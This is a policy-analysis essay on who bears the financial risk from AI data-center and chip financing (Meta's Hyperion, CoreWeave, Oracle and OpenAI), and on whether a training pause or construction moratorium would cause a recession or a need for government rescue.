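Meta has agreed to rent the campus under five consecutive four-year leases, starting in 2029. Each time a lease comes up for renewal, Meta can leave all or part of the site. If it does, the venture sells the vacated property, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a minimum set in the contract, an arrangement called a residual value guarantee. *The coming debt deluge?*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, notes that the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. That should include every date on which Meta could leave before the bonds mature: 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045.

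Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Meta leaves in 2033, when Beignet still owes $25 billion. The guaranteed minimum is also $25 billion, but the campus sells for only $15 billion. Meta then pays the $10 billion difference, and the bondholders get all their money back. They would lose money only if Meta couldn't or wouldn't pay. The owners get nothing, so Blue Owl's investors lose their whole stake.

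Meta pays for this arrangement through higher interest. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow the money itself, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. In return, Meta doesn't have to report the future rent or the guarantee as a liability, although it is certain to owe one or the other. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but marked it as a critical audit matter, a label for the most difficult judgments in an audit.

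### What a slowdown would do to Hyperion's lenders

Beignet has $1.12 in available cash for every $1 due on its debt, according to a figure from Van Nieuwerburgh cited by Schmedders (2026) in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. It could therefore lose only about 11% of its income before falling short, while the illustrative site in the previous section could lose 28%. But Beignet's income is rent, which doesn't depend on what Meta earns from AI.

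A training pause would therefore hurt Meta's shareholders long before it hurt the bondholders. The campus would earn less than Meta had hoped, but Meta could still pay for it out of its advertising income. A construction moratorium is harder to assess because Hyperion isn't finished. The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, reports that Meta must pay rent even if construction runs late, and must cover costs above 105% of the budget. Those terms deal with delays and overruns, so a ban that stopped the work for good could end in a long legal dispute.

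Bondholders can also lose money without a default if the market price of their bonds falls. Schmedders points out that a negative S&P outlook for Meta also brought negative outlooks for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a vehicle that had raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in Texas. Investors who had bought both vehicles' bonds to spread their risk were therefore exposed to Meta through both.

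PIMCO's funds put about $18 billion into the Hyperion debt. By late October 2026 they had sold about half of it at a profit. Bond prices later fell because technology companies were issuing so much new debt.

That fall in prices suggests that some lenders might benefit from a slowdown. A Hyperion bondholder earns the same interest whether or not Meta builds a much more capable model, but is worse off if Meta borrows heavily to try. A training pause that reduced Meta's borrowing might therefore make its existing lenders safer. Shareholders might lose from a pause, because they would keep most of the profit from a breakthrough. So a slowdown could divide Meta's investors, at least while the company's other businesses stay healthy.

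### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave rents out computing and has no advertising income to help repay its debts, so its lenders rely on its customers' payments and its chips. In a typical loan, the company signs a contract with a customer, borrows against that contract to buy chips, and pledges the chips to the lender. The customer's payments repay the loan. If the payments stop, the lender can take the chips and sell them.

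In 2024 CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion in this way. The lenders included funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, as well as CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec. According to Schmedders, Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Another CoreWeave loan lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the company will have to find new business to make the final payments.

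A slowdown could make that difficult, especially if labs had just stopped training and were giving up capacity. But CoreWeave has some protection, because Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy its unsold capacity until 2032 in a deal worth $6.3 billion.

Lenders have become much more willing to accept chips as security. *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, a post on the investment blog abhcm, reports that the interest rate on CoreWeave's equipment loans fell from about 15% to less than 6% in under three years. By March 2026 the loans had an A rating, so pension funds and insurers that can buy only highly rated debt could invest in them.

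Investors who lend to CoreWeave without collateral are much more nervous. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%. The prices come from different months, so the comparison is rough, but investors seem to trust particular customers and chips far more than they trust the company as a whole.

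Anthropic's chips are financed in a similar way. Stefan Hepp of the University of Chicago's business school describes the deal in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and their manufacturer, Broadcom, covers any shortfall. Holders of the senior notes can rely on that promise, while holders of the junior notes depend on what the chips are worth.

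Hepp objects that Broadcom's own income depends on building AI chips, so its guarantee is weakest when lenders are most likely to need it. An agreed pause could create this problem, because if several labs stopped paying for chips in the same year, used chips would flood the market just as Broadcom's sales were falling. Continued inference would limit the damage by giving the chips another use. A construction moratorium would help lenders whose chips were already running, but could leave others with new chips and no building to put them in.

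### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle is in a weaker position than Meta because one lab, OpenAI, accounts for so much of its future business. OpenAI has no public credit rating, so a data-center developer can't easily borrow billions of dollars against its promise to pay rent. Oracle can sign the lease instead and sell the computing to OpenAI. Van Nieuwerburgh describes such labs as effectively renting a larger company's creditworthiness.

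The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent to its landlords. The landlords' lenders would rely on Oracle for repayment, but Oracle's ability to pay would depend partly on how fast OpenAI's sales grew.

S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026. A lower rating generally makes borrowing more expensive, and insurers usually have to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. PIMCO had invested $10 billion in debt for an Oracle data center in April and had sold about half of it by late October.

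A training pause could hurt Oracle's lenders more than Meta's, even if OpenAI kept all its current customers. OpenAI signed its contract with Oracle expecting much higher revenue, and Oracle's older software business is far smaller than Meta's advertising business. Letting OpenAI spread its payments over more years would reduce the risk of default, but Oracle would then need its own landlords to wait longer for their rent.

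### How much each group holds

Central banks have tried to measure who has money in AI, but they count different things. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 figure for the largest US banks' exposure is close to $1 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), this covers large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and the utilities involved. A loan to a utility counts even if the utility also earns revenue from hundreds of thousands of households. The banks would lose only a fraction of the $1 trillion in any plausible slowdown.

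Lichtenberg reports that the Fed found the riskier parts of data center debt outside banks, among high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to firms and often sell shares to the public) and other private lenders. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly concludes that euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but have close ties to non-banks that have more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in October 2025 that US and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to non-bank financial firms, most of it unrelated to AI.

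The total amount of private credit for AI is uncertain because funds don't have to publish their loans. Hepp estimates private credit for AI infrastructure at about $200 billion. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reached a similar figure in January 2026 for private loans to AI companies. AI's share of all private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, according to an OECD estimate in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

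The exposure of life insurers and pension funds is even harder to separate out. Together with bond funds and other institutions, they hold about $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds, which are among the safest AI investments. Some also hold stakes in private credit funds, and Hepp expects pension plans and endowments to absorb many of those funds' losses. Insurers owned by private equity firms would probably lose money too. Large life insurers already have historically high leverage, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's report.

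Households are exposed mainly through shares. By the Bank of England's count, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index then had about $50,000 in AI companies, perhaps without choosing any of them. The Bank drew its list from the holdings of AI-themed funds, so it includes firms that earn much of their money in other ways. Oliver Wyman's *How An AI Bubble Burst Could Shake Global Financial Markets* (2026) counts only seven technology giants and puts the share at 35%.

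| Holder | Latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion, November 2026 | The Fed's broad count, including technology firms, private credit funds and utilities |
| Private credit funds | About $200 billion, 2026 | Hepp's estimate for AI infrastructure |
| Bond funds, insurers and pension funds | About $520 billion, 2026 | Unsecured hyperscaler bonds only; no split by holder |
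| S&P 500 index funds | About half of each fund's value, June 2026 | Shares in companies that AI-themed funds hold |

These rows overlap, since a bank may lend to a private credit fund that lends to a data center. They also exclude the Bank of England's widely quoted figure of more than $4 trillion, which Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported in November. That figure counts the hyperscalers' own debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, so it shows how much they may have to pay but very little about how much savers would lose.

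### Estimates of losses in a crash

Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, published the best-known estimate of the potential losses in The Economist in October 2025. If share prices fell as much as they did after the dot-com boom, American households would lose more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's US GDP, and foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion. These figures are so large mainly because Americans own far more shares than in 2000, and foreigners own far more American shares. The estimate does not cover how likely such a fall is.

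In Hepp's stress test, the share losses are $10 trillion to $14 trillion and cover only AI-linked companies. Permanent losses on debt are much smaller, at $60 billion to $140 billion, because a fall in a company's share price doesn't stop it from paying its lenders or its rent. Junior investors would lose first, and most of them are outside the banking system. Like Gopinath's, this is an illustration of severe stress, not a forecast.

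Whether AI investment is financed with shares or debt affects how far losses spread, as well as how large they are. A saver who owns shares outright becomes poorer when they fall but owes nothing on them, while a lender that loses money may stop lending to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

In the Bank of England's July scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government debt. About half the resulting damage to the UK economy comes from more expensive credit, and only about 36% from falling share prices. Even so, the scenario was no worse than the stress tests that UK banks had already passed.

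Losses on shares can also spread when investors bought the shares with borrowed money, and the Bank warns that hedge funds have been doing much more of this. A fund that loses money on AI shares may have to sell government bonds to repay its lenders. In November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of value in a single week. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which amplified the fall, but the Bank found little effect on other markets, and prices partly recovered soon afterward. The week's loss was about a fifth of the loss Gopinath had described for households alone, so the episode shows only that markets can withstand a moderate shock.

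Schmedders, who teaches finance at the business school IMD, is more worried about credit than Hepp is. Investors could mark down stocks, bonds and private loans together once they realized that all of them depended on a few technology giants. Lenders might then refuse to refinance existing projects. A cut in the giants' spending plans could be enough to cause this, even if none of them defaulted.

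Hepp expects losses to come more slowly. Private lenders don't usually depend on short-term funding that can be withdrawn overnight, as many banks did in 2008, and their loans rarely trade. Losses might appear over several years as delayed projects, failed refinancings and lower valuations. Hepp is probably right about the private funds, but Schmedders' argument may fit developers who need new loans every year. That argument also applies quite directly to an agreed slowdown, which would probably cut spending plans.

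### Why a slowdown would differ from a crash

These estimates all start from a fall in the value of AI companies, and none models a deliberate slowdown by a government or a group of labs. The Bank of England's scenario, for instance, begins with investors deciding that AI will be less productive and less profitable than they had thought. Regulation could also make AI companies lose value. Hepp notes that in July 2026 US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models, and lists regulation among the things that could weaken demand for computing. But a policy that leaves existing AI in use should usually destroy less value than a discovery that AI isn't worth much.

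A simple model shows why the expected length of the pause is so important. Suppose a company's profits would grow forever at a rate *g*, and investors discount future profits at a higher rate *r*. A pause then freezes profits at today's level for *T* years, after which growth resumes at the old rate. The share of the company's value that investors lose is:

*Loss = (g ÷ r) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T)*

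With growth of 7% and a discount rate of 10%, a one-year pause costs shareholders about 6% of the company's value, a three-year pause 17%, a five-year pause 27% and a permanent pause 70%. A fall of 45%, as in the Bank of England's scenario, would require investors to expect a pause of almost 11 years.

If AI companies' shares fell 17% and other shares didn't move, a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $8,500. That would be painful for someone about to retire, but similar to an ordinary bad year in the stock market.

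The model understates the losses from a slowdown in several ways. Chip makers' profits would fall during a pause instead of staying level, because they depend on new orders. Investors may have priced in very fast growth over the next few years, which a pause would interrupt. They might also doubt a government's promise that the pause would end. If the law set no end date, or made restarting depend on a safety test that nobody yet knew how to pass, share prices could fall almost as far as under a permanent ban.

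On the other hand, companies would probably build less during a pause, which could leave them with more money to pay lenders and shareholders. A crash would also force them to cut spending, but probably after revenue had fallen short of expectations and lenders had become reluctant to lend. Unlike an ordinary crash, a government pause could be announced in advance and could allow companies to finish half-built sites.

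Some of the losses might happen without a slowdown. Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that, through 2030, AI revenue will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. If that is roughly right, many investors will lose money anyway. The cost of a slowdown is only the additional loss, though voters whose pensions shrank after a new law would probably blame the law for all of it.

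### Do pension funds and insurers resist regulation?

These losses can block a slowdown only if someone acts on them, and pension savers are poorly placed to do so. A teacher's contributions may go to a pension plan that invests in a private credit fund, which lends to a financing vehicle that buys chips for a lab. The Bank of England warns that even financial firms may not know the full extent of their exposure to AI, and the teacher has almost no chance of knowing theirs.

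Professional investors may not think of themselves as AI investors either. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), in a journal for institutional property investors, observes that investors price the debt of the largest hyperscalers closer to US government bonds than to AI. People who believe they own something like a government bond have little reason to campaign about AI policy, and if they are wrong about the risk, they will find out only after the policy has passed.

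Pension funds also have reasons to want AI regulated. A large fund invests in nearly the whole economy, so a cyberattack or a serious AI accident could damage hundreds of its other investments. The Bank of England's July report warns about AI debt in one chapter and about the danger that frontier models pose to banks' computer systems in another.

Van Nieuwerburgh suggests that households could partly protect themselves against losing work to AI by owning AI investments. If development slowed, those investments would be worth less, but the households would also need less protection. A worker with 25 years until retirement may well care more about keeping their job than about the value of their shares.

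Few pension funds or insurers have taken a public position on AI regulation. The clearest example is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which is one of the world's largest owners of technology shares. In 2023 its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, called on governments to regulate AI. The fund could lose heavily if AI shares fell. In one of its own stress tests, an AI correction cut its value by as much as 35%. But Tangen was asking for rules on how companies use AI, not for a halt to training.

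In 2024 index funds belonging to the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Norway's fund and Legal & General, a major manager of British pension money, supported the proposal, which failed with about 37.5% of the vote. A disclosure rule costs shareholders very little, so their voting for one is weak evidence of how they would react to a pause in AI training.

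Insurers have mostly acted to limit their own losses from AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Slower AI development may cause losses for insurers that hold AI bonds, but it may also prevent losses for those that cover businesses against AI mistakes.

Climate policy offers more examples. Hundreds of institutional investors, including pension funds that own shares in oil companies, have signed statements asking governments for stricter climate rules. They have typically wanted predictable rules with long transition periods rather than a sudden ban. A pension fund might likewise accept an AI slowdown with a clear timetable but oppose one that began next month.

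Lenders who are worried about AI have so far preferred to sell their exposure. Faisal mentions reports that Citi and JPMorgan were trying to sell some of their AI loans, and that the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a deal to shift the risk on about €500 million of data center loans. Some private credit funds had become more selective about new deals. Selling is usually easier than lobbying, but it only passes the exposure to someone else, who might be more willing to lobby.

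The asset managers that invest savers' money, such as Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and BlackRock, probably have the strongest reason to fight a slowdown. They know which projects they have financed, earn fees from running the funds, and are far better organized than millions of savers. There is no prominent case of one of them stopping a proposal to slow frontier AI, but governments have not yet come close to adopting one that would seriously threaten their investments.

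Officials could also hesitate to slow AI development, even without pressure from investors, if they feared for pensions or the financial system. They would have little good evidence on whether that fear was justified. Lichtenberg reports that Fed staff have started to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment, but neither describes a training pause that leaves today's models running.

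## The argument that a slowdown would cause a recession

Some opponents of a slowdown say that it would hurt the whole US economy, including people who own no shares. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI investment provides a large part of US economic growth.
2. A slowdown would sharply reduce that investment.
3. Other spending would not rise fast enough to replace it.

If all three are true, the economy might well shrink. That is a reason to reject a slowdown only if a recession would be worse than the dangers a slowdown is meant to reduce.

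### Who makes the argument

Larry Fink, CEO of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told CNBC on October 14, 2026, that if the US imposed a moratorium on data centers, "we will be in a recession" (Faridi 2026, *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Warns That Halting AI Data Center Construction Could Trigger*). In a fuller account, *贝莱德CEO Larry Fink警告：AI基建已成美国经济支柱，暂停数据中心建设将触发衰退*, 赵 reports that Fink said the US economy now depends largely on AI infrastructure spending, which creates demand for construction workers, computing hardware and power equipment.

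Besides holding Hyperion bonds, BlackRock belongs to a partnership that aims to invest up to $30 billion of equity in AI, data centers and energy. Fortune (2025) describes the partnership's first deal, a $40 billion data center purchase, as one of BlackRock's largest infrastructure investments.

Fink widened the warning after the Democrats won the November midterm elections. According to 凤凰网's *贝莱德CEO警告：若加强AI监管，美国经济或陷衰退* (2026), he told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the US could fall into recession if it tightened AI regulation. In the same interview, he proposed turning AI chips into securities, as banks do with car loans and mortgages. Asset managers would earn fees from this.

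David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar argument on X in November 2025. He wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable reported the post and said Sacks was relying on a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment made up nearly half of US GDP in the first half of the year. That should be nearly half of GDP *growth*, since AI investment is only about 2% of GDP. Sacks later denied that he was calling for a bailout.

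Sacks went further in May 2026, after leaving his White House job, and wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* notes that he still sat on the president's council of science advisers. The New York Times had reported in November 2025 that he or his firm held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he disputed the article. He also had a political reason to credit AI with the country's growth, because he had led the administration's effort to speed up AI development and loosen AI regulation.

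Trump has used the argument too. Gizmodo quotes a November 2025 post in which he warned that state regulation was "threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" and called for a single federal standard. The next month he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He also wanted to beat China and had allies in the industry, so it is hard to know whether the growth argument influenced that decision.

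### How investment adds to growth

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, and subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other categories include goods made abroad. If a US company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, so US GDP doesn't change.

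Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. A country that spends $600 billion on data centers this year and $600 billion next year gets no growth from them in the second year, even though just as many people are building them. For any type of investment:

*Contribution to growth = share of GDP × growth rate of the spending × (1 − imported share)*

Rising share prices add to growth indirectly, because people who feel richer spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. JPMorgan estimates that 30 AI-linked stocks created more than $5 trillion of wealth in a year and probably led to about $180 billion of extra consumer spending, or about 3.6 cents for each dollar of new wealth (Bloomberg News, in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, ING economist Knightley assumes only 1.5 cents, because most shares belong to rich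 households, which spend less of each extra dollar. Knightley still gets a sizable effect of 0.44% of GDP, but only by crediting AI with the entire rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT's release.

### Why the estimates differ

The highest estimates usually count all technology investment and ignore imports. In May, Sacks claimed that AI was 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) traces this claim to official figures in which information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth. Those categories include office laptops and drug research.

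A share of growth can also sound more important than it is. In the same quarter, consumer spending added 1.08 points and business investment 1.48, which together exceed the total of 2 because other parts of GDP shrank. It would be just as correct to say that consumers provided more than half of growth. And on Sacks's numbers, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5% if AI had contributed nothing, so it would not have halted.

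Other estimates are much lower. Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth in 2025 because imports offset the investment. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* objects that this estimate leaves out buildings, power equipment, and spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, counts only the amount by which AI-related investment exceeded its normal contribution. Bivens works at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions. At the high end is *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from Apollo, which helped finance Anthropic's chips.

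| Estimate | Period | Contribution to US growth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman's 2025 estimate | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | All information processing equipment and software; ignores imports |
| Bloomberg Economics | First half of 2025 | About 1 point of 1.6 | AI capital spending after imports |
| Bivens | First half of 2025 | 0.35 points | Only the excess over the 2007–2019 average; ignores imports |
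| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Basically zero | After imports |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points | After imports; includes buildings and AI services |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 36% of growth | Computers, software and data centers, after imports |
| Apollo | Three quarters, published November 2026 | 1.3 points of about 2 | AI investment, mostly software and computers |

The Bloomberg figure is equivalent to a little over 60% of growth, and many economists at the time agreed that AI accounted for more than half. Knightley's figures vary widely with the definition used. The broadest measure of technology investment gives 50% of growth in the second quarter of 2026, a narrower one gives 44%, and subtracting imports lowers it to 36%. Knightley concludes that AI provides about a third of growth.

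The most useful estimate for judging a slowdown comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), by the Harvard economist who also produced the 92% figure. The paper used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the data center buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom. The effect was small because most of the equipment came from abroad and the Fed kept interest rates higher than it otherwise would have, which held back housing and other investment.

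Furman also considers a reversal of the boom. Because the model is roughly symmetric, GDP would fall by about 0.6% and unemployment would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, though both would change faster than they did during the boom. By comparison, US unemployment rose by about five points in the 2008 financial crisis. Furman stresses that these estimates come from one model. They cover the loss of what AI has added so far, which is less than a complete stop to data center spending.

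### What happens if the spending stops

Suppose that AI investment is 2% of GDP and would grow by 40% next year without a slowdown, which is close to the growth Fitzgerald expects from the hyperscalers in 2027. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that computing parts, mostly imported, make up as much as three-quarters of the cost of a data center. If companies import 80% of those parts and buy everything else domestically, imports are 60% of the total cost.

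| AI investment next year | Contribution before imports | Contribution after imports | Loss compared with the boom, after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 40% | +0.8 points | +0.3 points | |
| Stops growing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 points |
| Falls by a quarter | −0.5 points | −0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Halts | −2.0 points | −0.8 points | 1.1 points |

An economy that would have grown by 2% with the boom would grow by 1.7% if AI investment stopped growing, 1.5% if that investment fell by a quarter and 0.9% if it halted. Without the adjustment for imports, the estimate for a halt would be a 0.8% contraction, so most of the case that a recession is certain depends on ignoring chip imports. The import share is uncertain, though. If imports were only a third of AI investment, a halt would directly take 1.3 points off growth, and the economy would barely grow.

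US recessions are usually declines in activity that spread through the economy and last more than a few months. A sudden halt could produce one very bad quarter, because it would cut GDP by 0.8% at once while the rest of the economy added about 0.4%. The downturn would become a recession if the damage spread, for example if laid-off construction workers spent less or lenders became nervous.

Falling share prices could also reduce consumer spending. Bivens considers a $10 trillion fall in household share wealth. If households spent two cents less for each dollar lost, consumer spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Combined with a halt in AI investment, this would lower growth to about 0.2%, before counting any further layoffs. In the briefing slides *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens calls a 1% shock "halfway to recession," because the economy's sustainable long-run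 growth rate is probably under 2% and unemployment starts to rise when growth falls to 1%.

So Fink's warning is believable if nearly all AI investment stops, share prices crash at the same time, and the government does little in response. It is much less believable in milder scenarios.

### Which slowdowns would cut investment that much?

A construction moratorium stops the part of AI spending with the largest domestic share. In the example, buildings and power equipment are a quarter of AI investment, or about 0.5% of GDP, and nearly all of that is domestic. Chips and other computing parts are 1.5% of GDP, but the domestic portion is only 0.3% of GDP. A moratorium that stopped work at every site could therefore take 0.5% off GDP before companies canceled any chip orders. Over the following year or so, it would also stop many chip orders, because new chips need a building with power.

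This is probably an upper estimate. In July 2025 the US was spending about $41 billion a year on data center construction, only about 0.1% of GDP, though the pace has risen since. A ban on new projects only would also do much less damage at first, because builders would finish the sites they had started. Fink's claim applies best to a sudden federal ban on all construction, and even that might slow growth sharply without causing a recession.

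A training pause would mainly reduce orders for chips. If it cut AI investment by a quarter, and the entire cut fell on computing parts, it would directly reduce US GDP by about 0.1%, because suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear most of the loss. The US loss may be somewhat higher, since part of the price of an imported chip is profit for Nvidia, an American company.

The pause would also reduce share prices. In the simple model from the previous section, investors who expect a three-year pause mark AI shares down by 17%. Bivens puts household share wealth at about $40 trillion. If half of that is in AI companies, households would lose $3.4 trillion and cut their spending by about 0.2% of GDP. With all the effects combined, including the loss of the growth that the boom would have brought, the economy would grow by about 1.4% instead of 2%.

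That would be a weak year, but not a recession. If investors thought the pause was permanent, the same method implies that spending would fall by 0.9% of GDP and the economy would grow by around 0.7%. Announcing an end date or clear conditions for restarting would therefore protect the wider economy as well as shareholders.

Testing and licensing rules would do less damage. At worst, companies might stop increasing their investment while they waited to see what regulators would approve, which would subtract about 0.3 points. Fink's later warning about tighter AI regulation isn't well supported if it covers rules like these. But Fink gave it when markets were expecting new limits on data center construction, and may have meant those.

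The effect of agreed pacing would depend on whether it changed what companies bought. If the labs slowed their training but the hyperscalers still had customers waiting for computing power, investment might keep growing. A full shutdown is the most likely to cause a recession, because it would end nearly all AI investment and probably crash share prices. Businesses that rely on AI would also suddenly have to work without it, an effect the table doesn't include.

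### Could other spending fill the gap?

The Fed could respond to a fall in AI spending by cutting interest rates, and Furman's estimate already assumes such a response. AI is adding demand to an economy that the Fed considers to be at full employment, with inflation above target, so the Fed has to hold back other spending. Morningstar suggests that AI's main effect on the economy so far may be higher interest rates, not faster growth. If that is right, a slowdown would allow lower rates, and more people could afford mortgages.

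Lower interest rates take months to have much effect, and the Fed might hesitate to cut them while inflation is high. Congress could act faster by sending money to households. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends rate cuts and aid to struggling families if AI spending slows and a recession follows. Bivens warns that recent cuts to food aid and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, have weakened the support that rises automatically in a downturn. Policy could probably offset most of the harm from a gradual slowdown, but a sudden halt would do some damage before policy took effect.

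Workers, electricity and money could also move to other uses. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, US data center investment tripled, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because spending elsewhere fell, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. Knightley thinks technology spending has displaced other business investment. If so, some of that investment would return once AI companies stopped competing for the same electricians, power and funds.

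But Bivens blames tariffs, deportations and uncertainty about policy for much of the weakness elsewhere, and a slowdown in AI wouldn't fix any of those. Some resources would still move easily. An electrician can wire a hospital instead of a data center, and an area with spare power could use it for factories or homes, but a production line for AI chips is much harder to repurpose.

### Is a recession now worse than a crash later?

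If AI investment is going to collapse eventually, a slowdown might only bring the recession forward, and could also make it smaller. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports on a Brookings paper in which AI infrastructure spending averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032. If imports made up the same share of spending as they do now, a halt from that level would directly reduce GDP by about 1.5%, compared with 0.8% today.

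Waiting would then be better only if the chance of a later collapse were below about 55%. This comparison is very rough, because it ignores the country's growth in the meantime and assumes that a slowdown today would prevent the later crash rather than set one off. The reply works for people who already think AI investment is a bubble, but it will not persuade anyone who expects the data centers to pay for themselves.

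Some people would accept a recession if it made a disaster much less likely. Suppose a slowdown cost the US 3% of one year's GDP, or around $900 billion. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. By that standard, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion, so the slowdown would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about one in 5,000. If the true cost of the recession were ten times higher, because long unemployment ruins careers and health, a cut of about one in 500 would still justify it.

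These numbers make it hard to reject every slowdown on economic grounds alone. But it is difficult to show that a particular slowdown would reduce the risk at all. If training moved to another country, Americans could suffer the recession and still face most of the danger. A construction moratorium looks especially weak by this standard, because it would probably hurt the US economy more than a training pause would, and labs could keep training more capable models in their existing data centers.

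## "Too big to fail" and the prospect of government rescue

A government that fears a recession might refuse to slow AI, and it might also rescue AI companies that run out of money. A company is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to step in. If AI companies have reached that position, lenders may treat them as safer than they are, and officials may see any threat to the companies' income, including a slowdown, as a threat to the whole economy.

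Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, gave the usual definition. A firm is too big to fail if its "size, complexity, interconnectedness, and critical functions" mean that its sudden liquidation would badly hurt the financial system and the economy. Zhang applies these criteria to the large AI firms as a group in *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* and finds them huge and closely tied to each other, but thinks the economy could still manage without AI. The results vary more when the criteria are applied to individual companies.

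### Which AI companies meet the criteria?

OpenAI is the most interconnected frontier AI developer. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion at Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI. Its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. The deals are complex because some companies are on both sides of them. Nvidia, for example, promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

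In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment firm PGIM, explained how a failure could spread. Other companies buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, so if OpenAI stumbled, they might buy far fewer. The chips that secure other firms' loans would then be worth less. But OpenAI's function is less critical than its finances suggest, because most ChatGPT users could switch to a rival within a day. Singh did not expect the government to rescue OpenAI.

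Anthropic has also promised enormous sums to a few suppliers, and many businesses use its models every day. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to those models through their own clouds, so they would have the means and a reason to keep the models running if Anthropic went bankrupt. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion on hand after its share sale, so it is unlikely to need a rescue soon.

Oracle's most critical business is its databases, which banks, hospitals and government agencies rely on and would struggle to replace quickly. That business has little to do with frontier AI. A bankruptcy court could keep it open while the lenders behind Oracle's data centers took losses. Even if the government rescued Oracle, it could protect the databases and let the AI expansion shrink.

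Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet meet all four criteria better than the labs do. An outage at Amazon's cloud in October 2025 disrupted banks, government websites and phone apps around the world. Meta is as large as some of these companies, but its social networks are less essential. All four companies are far from failing, because they made large profits from advertising, shopping or software before the AI boom.

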